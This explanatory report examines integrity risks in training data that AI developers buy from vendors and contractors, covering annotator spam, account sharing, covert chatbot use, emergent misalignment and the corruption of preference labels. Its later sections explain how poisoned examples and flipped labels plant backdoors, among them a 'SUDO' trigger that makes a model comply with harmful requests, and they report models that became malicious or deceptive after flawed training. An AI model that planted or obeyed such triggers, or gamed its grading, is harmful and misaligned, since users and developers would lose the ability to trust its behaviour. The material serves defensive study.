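# Integrity risks in purchased, licensed and contractor-supplied training data

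## How bought training data reaches a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its behaviour from data such as web pages, books, worked answers, ranked answers and graded exercises. Developers collect most of this data, by volume, from the public web and buy much of the rest. The sellers include firms that recruit freelance experts, start-ups that build simulated offices for models to practise in, publishers with archives, and dealers in private datasets. A vendor is a firm that sells a developer training data or the labour that makes it. Annotators are the people a vendor pays to write, label, rank or grade training examples, and most of them are contractors. Because an item may pass through several firms and many people before it reaches the developer, someone can make it carelessly, fake it or alter it, and the model will still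 learn from it.

Developers disclose these purchases only in outline. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a standard form the company had to complete for its model Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, commercial licences with rightsholders, and private datasets from other third parties. It names none of the sellers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied a later model, adds that outside "data work platforms" supply workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 card, which states more plainly that the training data included data from labelling services and paid contractors.

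### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Most of the data comes from web crawls, and developers add licensed archives and purchased datasets to the same mix. A pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, helpful or not. Developers turn it into an assistant in later stages, collectively called post-training. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer on the data-labelling trade, places the paid human labour in these later stages.

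After pretraining, the developer usually trains the model to imitate demonstration data, which consists of worked examples of good answers or actions. The training rule is almost the same as in pretraining, but the data is far more selective. An annotator may write an example from scratch, such as a lawyer's answer to a question about a lease. Other examples are step-by-step recordings of a person or a model completing a task on a computer.

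Preference data records which of two answers to the same question an annotator judged better. The developer uses it to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators' choices therefore affect the main model indirectly, through scores on answers that no annotator has read.

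A model can learn by trial and error, without an example to copy, in a training environment, which is a simulated setting with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a cloned Bloomberg terminal, the screen on which traders look up financial data. A task might ask for the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures. The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces whatever the better-scoring attempts had in common. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. The developer buys the environment, the tasks and the graders. Some graders are short programs, and others are rubrics, which are written marking schemes that another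 model applies.

Developers can use one purchase in more than one stage of training. They also save successful attempts from an environment and use them as demonstrations. One founder told Barber and Denain that vendors can hardly tell how a customer uses their product.

### From order to training run

Suppose a developer wants its next model to be better at bookkeeping and orders 2,000 tasks in a simulated accounting program. In one task, the model must find out why a small firm's ledger does not match its bank statement.

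The order starts as a specification of the skills to cover, the difficulty, the format and the kind of marking. This specification is sensitive because it reveals what the developer is trying to improve, but it has to be shared outside the company. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet of websites that gig workers were to use or avoid while improving Claude. The vendor Surge AI reportedly created the spreadsheet, which stayed in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider raised the matter.

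The vendor's managers turn the specification into instructions and find people to do the work, sometimes through another company. Privacy International recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that annotators in Kenya working for the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to the vendor Scale AI. Their projects ran under code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". The trade has changed a good deal since then, but this kind of secrecy still makes it harder for an annotator to target a particular developer. It also leaves the developer dependent on the vendor to say who did the work.

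The annotator in our example is an accountant, who invents a ledger, hides a discrepancy in it, writes the correct solution and drafts the rubric. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this division of labour, in which software engineers build the environment and specialists design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns reward. The accountant therefore sets the question and decides what counts as a right answer. A reviewer checks the task against the instructions, and may correct it or send it back. If no model solves it, the vendor may ask a second annotator to try it blind, to find out whether it is possible.

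Finally, the vendor bundles the approved tasks into a delivery, which the developer accepts or rejects as a whole. The environment often comes as a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The developer's engineers test and filter the delivery, mix it with other data and start the training run.

The table below shows the access that each job requires. Actual permissions differ from firm to firm.

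| Step | Who can read the item | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The developer's data team, the vendor's managers | The developer's data team |
| Instructions | The vendor's managers, every annotator on the project | The vendor's managers |
| Subcontracting | The subcontractor's managers | The same managers, if the work passes through their systems |
| Writing | The annotator, and any AI tool the annotator consults | The annotator |
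| Review | The reviewer, the vendor's quality staff | The reviewer, the vendor's quality staff |
| Storage and delivery | The vendor's engineers, anyone who holds their passwords | The vendor's engineers, anyone who holds their passwords |
| Intake | The developer's data engineers | The developer's data engineers |
| Training run | The developer's researchers | The developer's researchers, until the run reads the item |

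At the storage stage, an engineer or intruder can edit the accountant's rubric after it has been reviewed. The edit comes after all the vendor's human checks, and the file still carries the reviewer's approval. OpenAI passes contractors' work through its own private platform, Feather. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with its vendors and makes most of them use set technical frameworks. Such platforms can reduce the number of places where an item waits in someone else's storage, but they don't fix an item that was bad when the annotator typed it.

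### The market in late 2026

The most visible vendor is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 with a recruiting tool. On November 10, 2026, its chief executive, Foody, announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The valuation had doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), even though Mercor had meanwhile lost Meta's business because of a security breach, as *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July.

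Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but far fewer work on a given day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Riley cites a statement by Foody that revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, with about two thirds of revenue going to contractors. Two thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, which is close to The Star's figure.

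Mercor's larger rivals include Surge AI, Turing and Handshake. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that Surge AI's annual revenue was close to $1 billion. Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024 but lost most of its work for other developers after Meta absorbed much of the company. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). More than 35 smaller start-ups sell environments. Kourabi and Patel found that almost all of them had at most three customers and fewer than 20 employees, which leaves few people for security or independent review.

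The same vendors increasingly serve developers in competing countries. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. China also has its own vendors. Investors valued one at $1 billion on $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

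Vendors have changed in what they sell as well as in size. The older trade was cheap labelling, such as marking pedestrians in video, for which Privacy International records pay as low as $2 an hour in Kenya. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for such work. Vendors still sell cheap labelling, but the growth is in specialist judgement and graded tasks.

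Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most single graded tasks, and up to about $300,000 for a close replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same material to other developers. A developer that takes the cheaper option therefore shares any flaw in the task with competitors that buy it too. Graded tasks also cost more to check than simple labels. Almost anyone can confirm that a photograph contains a pedestrian, but checking the bookkeeping task requires another accountant.

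### Why a small dataset can matter so much

Demonstrations can affect a model far out of proportion to their share of its training data, because of how the training stages work. Ten thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens each total five million tokens, which is one two-millionth the size of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus.

Pretraining leaves the model able to behave in many ways, and post-training selects among them. Selecting a manner of answering takes far fewer examples than teaching a language. Post-training data also contains few examples that would contradict an error. On the web, a false statement about tax law is outnumbered by thousands of correct pages, but a set of demonstrations may contain only a dozen items on the subject, all by the same annotator.

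Later stages of training then multiply the effect of each item. A reward model applies what it learned from a modest number of choices to every answer it scores. A grader marks every attempt at its task, so one faulty rubric can reward the same wrong move dozens of times. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. A purchase may also affect more than the model it was bought for. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse simulated websites for later models and feed logs of earlier attempts back into training.

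Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. This is good evidence that post-training as a whole can greatly improve a model, but weaker evidence that small datasets can, because OpenAI was also spending far more computing power on trial and error. As an example of dataset size, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the public site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A vendor could supply a noticeable share of a collection that size in one delivery.

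### Poisoned examples and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has made or altered so that a model trained on it behaves as that person wants. A tired annotator's wrong answer may do as much harm, but it is not poisoning because the annotator did not intend it.

Suppose a developer buys 5,000 demonstrations for a cooking assistant, and a prankster at the vendor slips in 50 poisoned ones. In each, the question mentions Tuesday and the answer, otherwise sound, recommends adding cinnamon. If the prank works, the finished model recommends cinnamon whenever Tuesday comes up and gives ordinary advice the rest of the time. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the word, phrase or feature that activates it, here "Tuesday", is called its trigger. If the developer's tests never mention Tuesday, they will not reveal the backdoor.

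The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If the developer asks 200 new questions that mention Tuesday and the model recommends cinnamon in 170 of the answers, the rate is 85%. Some of those answers may have recommended cinnamon without the trigger, for example if the question was about apple pie, so the developer should ask the same 200 questions with "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday". If 30 of the new answers recommend cinnamon, the trigger accounts for a rise from 15% to 85%.

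Poisoning does not always create a backdoor. If the prankster had recommended cinnamon in answers to all kinds of questions, the model might have suggested it everywhere, and a few ordinary tests would probably have exposed it. The prank could also be carried out without demonstrations. An annotator could get a similar result by preferring the cinnamon answer whenever a question mentions Tuesday, and someone building a training environment could write a grader that gives that answer full marks on those questions.

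## What integrity means, and how ordinary shortcuts break it

In the cooking example, the developer believed that the vendor's annotators had written the demonstrations to order and that nobody had tampered with them. A prankster made that belief false, but an annotator who only wants to earn more or finish earlier can too, without thinking about what the model will learn. In both cases the data differs from what the vendor said about it, so a definition of integrity has to start from the vendor's statements.

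Data made by someone else has integrity when three claims are all true. The claim of true origin is that the data was made by the people or process the vendor named. The claim of conformity is that the data meets the specification. The third claim is that nobody has changed the data since it was made, apart from changes the vendor disclosed.

In the bookkeeping order, the claim of origin is that an accountant invented the ledger and wrote the solution and the rubric. The claim of conformity is that the ledger contains a discrepancy of the agreed difficulty and the rubric follows the agreed format. The claim of no alteration is that the developer opens the same file the reviewer approved. If the accountant copied the ledger from a textbook, the claim of origin is false. If an engineer edited the rubric after the review, the claim of no alteration is false, even if the reviewer would have approved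 the new version.

For bought data, integrity has to mean more than protection against unauthorised changes, which is often all it means in computer security. An annotator can fake an answer while typing it, and that answer can then be copied without any changes.

Because all three claims compare the data with a statement, the same file can have integrity under one description and lack it under another. If a vendor sells a thousand chatbot answers as the work of lawyers, the claim about their origin is false, but it would be true if the vendor sold them as chatbot answers. Data is also more likely to match its description when the vendor promises little. For example, a vendor could call almost anything "expert-written" if the contract never says who counts as an expert.

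Integrity is different from quality, which is how useful the data is for training. If a developer orders tasks that its model already solves every time, and the vendor delivers exactly those tasks, the data has integrity but poor quality, because the model will learn nothing from it. Integrity is also different from confidentiality, which concerns who has read the data. A competitor can read a rubric without changing it. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reported that Scale AI left project files for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. This put both confidentiality and integrity at risk. The legal right to use data is a separate matter too, since a dealer may sell a genuine archive that belongs to someone else.

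### Four test cases

Suppose the accountant writes $1,540 in the solution where the ledger gives $1,450, and the reviewer misses it. The origin is as stated and nobody has altered the file. Whether this honest mistake breaks the claim of conformity depends on what the contract promises. If it allows errors in 2% of tasks, 40 of the 2,000 may be wrong, and this one is a quality defect of the kind both sides expected. If 200 are wrong, the delivery fails its specification and lacks integrity, even if every accountant did their best. Motive is not part of the definition, but it affects what the developer should do next, because honest errors tend to be scattered, while an attacker puts errors where they help the attack.

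It might seem that this lets integrity swallow quality. It takes in only as much of quality as the parties wrote into the specification.

A correct answer that a worker secretly had a chatbot write is a harder case, because the buyer may have received better work than it ordered. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked freelance workers to summarise medical abstracts. The summaries that a classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the key terms, against 31% for those it attributed to people. They were also more alike, scoring 46% against 27% on a measure of similarity. A buyer who read the summaries one at a time would probably have preferred the chatbot's work, and would have noticed the similarity only after reading many.

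If a vendor promised human work but supplied chatbot output, the data's stated origin is false, however good the answers are. The buyer paid for the work of many independent people and may have received the output of a single model, which it could have queried directly for much less money. The loss is greater with preference data, because a chatbot's choice between two answers is not evidence of what a person would choose. Machine-written examples can also carry traits of the model that wrote them, without any sign in the wording.

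The boundary between human and synthetic text is blurred, though. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. Under the definition, the answer depends on the specification. If it permits help with grammar, an annotator who uses a chatbot to correct commas has broken no promise.

Work done on someone else's account also has a false origin, even when the work is good. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation of the trade in annotator accounts, quotes Victor, a Kenyan who worked on a Canadian's account in return for half the pay. Victor said the arrangement had lasted because of the "quality of the work submitted", and that many others lost their accounts because their work was poor. Victor may well be better at the job than the account's owner, but the qualifications, test results and work history attached to the account belong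 to someone else. If a set of answers later turns out to be wrong, the vendor cannot tell who wrote them or what else that person worked on. If the vendor bans the owner, the worker can find another account.

In the last case, an annotator has a friend in the accounting software business. The annotator picks only those problems small firms face that the friend's program handles better than its rivals, and writes honest solutions that recommend it. These examples are poisoned, even though every solution is correct, written by the person named as its author, and unaltered since. A model that learns from enough of them may start recommending the program to everyone.

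Each of these items passes all three tests on its own, but the specification can also apply to the delivery as a whole. If it called for a typical spread of small firms' problems, the delivery doesn't conform. If the vendor described how its staff chose the problems but left out this preference, the claim of origin is also false, because choosing is part of the process that made the dataset. But if nobody said anything about selection, the vendor has said nothing false, and the data meets the definition of integrity while still doing harm. This is the definition's weakest point. A better remedy than banning hidden aims is to specify how the vendor must choose examples. A ban would do little because a developer can check a delivery against a specification but not against an annotator's private purpose.

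### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, Inc. magazine published the best-known account of annotators taking shortcuts, drawing on Scale AI's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Blum's *Internal docs* described "spammy behavior" by unqualified contractors who were helping to train Google's Gemini models. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarised the findings for the news site Futurism.

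Scale was supposed to staff the project, called Bulba Experts, with experts in the relevant fields. Instead, according to the documents, spam flooded the project at times between March 2023 and April 2024. (Landymore gives the period as 11 months, but those dates span more than a year.) "Spam" here meant gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The gibberish and errors broke the claim of conformity, while the hidden use of GPT and the lack of experts broke the claim of origin.

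The contractors worked through two Scale platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributions, told Inc. that customers required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled Scale's allocation team sending 800 spammers to one team, where they spammed all of the tasks. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because catching them all became almost impossible. Some spammers Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

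Scale's countermeasures were crude. Managers refused or removed contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That shut out honest workers there and did little to stop anyone who could hide their location. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool for spotting chatbot text.

A spokesperson for Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and this reply can both be right, because spam can enter a vendor's system and be removed before delivery to the developer. The reporting contains no count of bad items in deliveries that Google accepted. The former contractors' testimony makes complete removal hard to believe, but they were describing the work as it came in. Landymore speculates about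 whether the spam explains the errors in Google's AI search summaries.

### The trade in annotator accounts

A spammer is harder to remove if they can buy a new identity. Vendors pay according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Spain earns far more per hour than one registered in Kenya. To open an account on Outlier, an applicant supplies a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. A person in a poorer country who gets these from someone in a richer country can do the same work for several times the money.

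Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, entered this market under false names. They first posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. Felix, a user with a Kenyan number, asked for Bartolome's personal details and began to register an Outlier account in that name. To look like a Spaniard, Felix used a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a household's internet connection. Platforms can recognise many commercial VPNs by their known addresses, but traffic from a residential proxy looks like any other home's. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for a photo of an identity document, and the reporters stopped there. Felix claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work.

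The reporters then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan asked for $70, then another $30 to get around fraud checks, and then $50 more. They paid $100 and received nothing.

In their second experiment, they advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya responded, including Victor. Jonathan supplied images, including project names and the proxy's address, as proof of having worked on an Italian account. Mugo offered a team for maths, physics and chemistry, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of Mugo's accounts. Kenya has many experienced annotators because Remotasks operated there on a large scale until it left in March 2024.

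The evidence is stronger for account sharing than for account sales. Several workers described their arrangements in detail and some produced screenshots, while the only purchase the reporters attempted was a scam. Some of the advertised accounts probably do not exist. If Mugo's claim of 40 blocked accounts is true, it suggests that the trade is organised and that Outlier catches some of it. Outlier did not answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the registered person does the work. It replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses behavioural signals to detect fraud.

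Business Insider's *AI training is booming* describes a wider market, with at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Business Insider also saw internal documents in which Scale recorded years of trouble with duplicate accounts, fraudulent accounts and VPN misuse. Tighter identity checks burden honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes five European privacy complaints from October 2026 that challenge Outlier's identity checks.

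Neither investigation shows what share of training data comes from borrowed accounts, but both give a reason to distrust the usual evidence of who did the work. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who had ordered data work through platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The buyers judged workers by stand-ins such as entry requirements and short trial tasks, and often had untested ideas about who the workers were. Someone using a borrowed account doesn't have to meet those requirements or pass those trials, because the account's owner already has.

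### Answers that annotators get from chatbots

An annotator with a genuine account can still hand the work to a chatbot. Researchers first measured this in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to shorten medical abstracts. General-purpose detectors did badly on this task. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 new ones from ChatGPT. It correctly classified about 99% of the examples held back from training.

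The classifier marked 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic when the threshold was a better-than-even probability that ChatGPT had written them. At a 98% threshold, it still marked 15 (33%). Keystroke records supported the result. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier marked all of them as human. Still, 46 summaries is a small sample, and few tasks are easier to hand to a chatbot.

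The larger study on Prolific, which supplied the figures on key terms above, followed that July. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers who had no instructions about chatbots used one. They then divided 720 people into nine groups to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. The estimate was 28% with no discouragement, and fell to 16% when they asked workers directly not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking people to use their own words made hardly any difference.

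Workers' self-reports were unreliable. The researchers caught 31 workers by impossible speed or by fragments of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, and only 11 of them admitted it. Among workers whose summaries the classifier judged human, those who received the direct request kept fewer of the key terms than those who had received no such request. A buyer who enforces the promised origin may therefore get somewhat lower-quality data.

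These are historical estimates for one easy task. Chatbots now read images, write in more varied styles and are built into browsers and phones, so hurdles such as showing the text as an image no longer do much to deter their use.

The most recent broad evidence comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, run between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, so it should not be compared with the 2023 estimates, which are shares of answers or workers. It could overstate the problem, because researchers who worry about chatbot use were more likely to take part, or understate it, because undetected use does not count. Among those with more than five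 years' experience, 60% reported chatbot use, which fits the idea that newer researchers miss some of it.

Almost all of the 44 had expected to find chatbot use, and about three quarters of those who expected it had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. The most common clues were AI-like writing and suspiciously quick work, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only five used automatic detectors. When they suspected an answer, 57% excluded it from their data, but 14% kept it without any special treatment. Researchers could choose more than one option, so these groups may overlap. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to help fill in this survey.

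Respondents disagreed about whether such help is always wrong. Of the 120 who gave a view, 61 described situations where some help would be acceptable, most often polishing the language, and 14 said it never was. An annotator could sincerely hold either opinion, so a project's instructions need to define "no AI" as much as they need to define "expert".

Academic crowd work is an imperfect guide to the commercial trade, where pay is higher and managers watch more closely, but commercial contractors also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for such shortcuts. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman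 told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate the output of AI models. Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software. The dismissals show that some contractors used AI and were caught, but they cannot be used to estimate how many others did.

### What wrong answers do to a model

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-4o (that is, trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to write insecure computer code. It then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI built on this discovery and found that training a model on bad car-repair advice also damaged its behavior well beyond car repair.

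Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether other kinds of wrong answer had the same effect. For each of eight subjects (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and further copies on secure or insecure code.

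They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it expressed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects produced broad misbehaviour of this kind, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a buyer to spot.

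The researchers attribute the spread to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Wrong advice is more likely to come from a careless or malicious character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character and its other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. One feature responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and lowering it in the damaged copies reduced misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour, although it may be only part of the mechanism.

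A vendor's delivery would normally mix right and wrong answers, so the proportions matter. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 items and found mild broad misbehaviour when 25% of health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500). Neither figure is a safe limit, because researchers studying deliberate poisoning had already changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data. The feature for dubious characters also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the health or code answers were bad. The 44 questions still showed no misbehaviour at that level, so a developer relying on them alone would have judged the model healthy.

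Wrong grading had a similar effect. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, by trial and error with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. Many of these runs also produced broad misbehaviour, which was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. A bad rubric can therefore do this kind of harm even if the vendor supplies no bad answers for the model to copy. However, these graders rewarded errors consistently, while a hurried annotator's rubric would more often do so by accident. In a separate test, models that learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive but did not show the broad misbehaviour.

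Ordinary spam would probably not have exactly the same effect. The wrong answers in these experiments were fluent, consistent and written by one model, and each copy was trained on a single subject. Spam from hundreds of contractors would vary more, and a developer would mix it with data from elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned on answers written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. The closest match to the experiment is a contractor who asks a chatbot for hundreds of answers in one specialist field and submits them unread, especially if the developer has no other source on that subject.

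The damage took little data to repair, at least in the case the researchers tested. They took the copy that had learned insecure code and trained it further on secure code, and after about 120 examples the misbehaviour had almost vanished. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with the original fault. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and on a wider set of tests some bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training. A developer repairing a model this way also needs a few hundred examples it knows to be correct, so it cannot take them unchecked from the vendor whose data caused the problem.

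## Annotators who corrupt preference labels

An annotator who ranks answers can do harm without writing any training text, by marking the worse of two answers as the better one. This is called flipping the label. It leaves both answers unchanged, so a buyer has to judge the pair again to detect it. The reward model is trained on the flipped label, and its scores are then used to train the main model. This two-stage method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and since 2023 researchers have been testing how many corrupted comparisons it can tolerate.

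### What a flipped label does to the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. The probability of preferring an answer scored a to one scored b is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. For each recorded choice, the training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. Training shifts the scores to reduce this penalty, in proportion to 1 − P, so an unlikely label moves them further than a likely one.

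Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. Answer A explains how to write to the landlord, and answer B suggests forging a receipt. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, which gives A a 73% probability of being preferred and B 27%. Suppose also that a training step changes the gap between the scores by exactly 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If an honest annotator picks A, the gap widens by 0.27, to 1.27, and the probability of A rises to 78%. If a dishonest annotator picks B, the gap shrinks by 0.73, to 0.27, and the probability of A falls to 57%. The dishonest label changes the gap nearly three times as much as the honest one.

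Honest labels on similar pairs limit the effect of dishonest ones. If 95% of annotators pick A on such pairs and 5% pick B, the best-fitting scores still put A about 2.9 points above B. To reverse the order, dishonest annotators would need to supply more than half of the labels on similar pairs. They can get that majority with few labels by adding a rare word to their own questions, because nobody else labels questions containing it. The reward model can then learn to prefer the worse answer when the word appears and the better one otherwise.

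### How the scores change the main model

In the second stage, the main model learns from the reward model's scores, often through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO maximises the score minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

A corrupted reward model changes the main model's behaviour only if the main model sometimes writes the kind of answer the reward model overrates. For example, if the main model never suggests forging a receipt, training cannot reinforce that suggestion. For a backdoor, the questions used in this training must also contain the trigger.

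An annotator who writes questions as well as ranking answers has more power to corrupt the model. They can ask for something harmful, which makes a harmful answer more likely, and they can include the trigger in the question, which carries it into the second stage if the developer reuses annotators' questions there. In the Anthropic dataset that many of these experiments use, the same person wrote each question and ranked the answers to it. Having someone else rank the answers would remove much of this power, because an annotator who only ranks has to rely on words already in the questions, and honest annotators also label questions with those words.

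Chatbot users can also corrupt preference labels to some extent if a developer trains on their feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. Because a model's answers vary at random, the attacker could write prompts that sometimes produced a false claim, then upvote those answers. After training on the votes, the model had learned invented facts and false financial news and was more likely to write insecure code. Annotators could use the same method, since they are paid to prompt models and rate answers all day.

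Annotators can also distort the result without preferring a bad answer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategyproof when annotators' choices are partly random. For example, an annotator with a mild political preference could pick the favoured side every time instead of six times in ten, and no single label would look false. RLHF becomes strategyproof in the limit where annotators always choose the answer they prefer, because they then have no strength of preference to exaggerate.

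### Early experiments with reward models

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the founding experiment on dishonest annotators. The attacker writes questions and ranks answers in order to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, added the word "SUDO" to a share of the questions and flipped the labels on those comparisons. They trained versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

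The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not "SUDO" appeared. Poisoning 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5%, cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. At 5% poisoning, accuracy with the trigger fell to 28%, and 10% poisoning hardly lowered it further.

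Getting the backdoor into the main model took ten times as much poisoned data, a share of 5% for both model sizes. At lower shares, the reward model's corrupted scores did not produce the backdoor in the main model under the standard PPO set-up. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because it already has to cope with honest annotators who disagree, and they note that the attacker cannot label the answers the model writes during PPO. A share of 3% was enough when they ran PPO twice over the questions or poisoned only conversations about murder, though the murder-only backdoor seldom worked on other topics.

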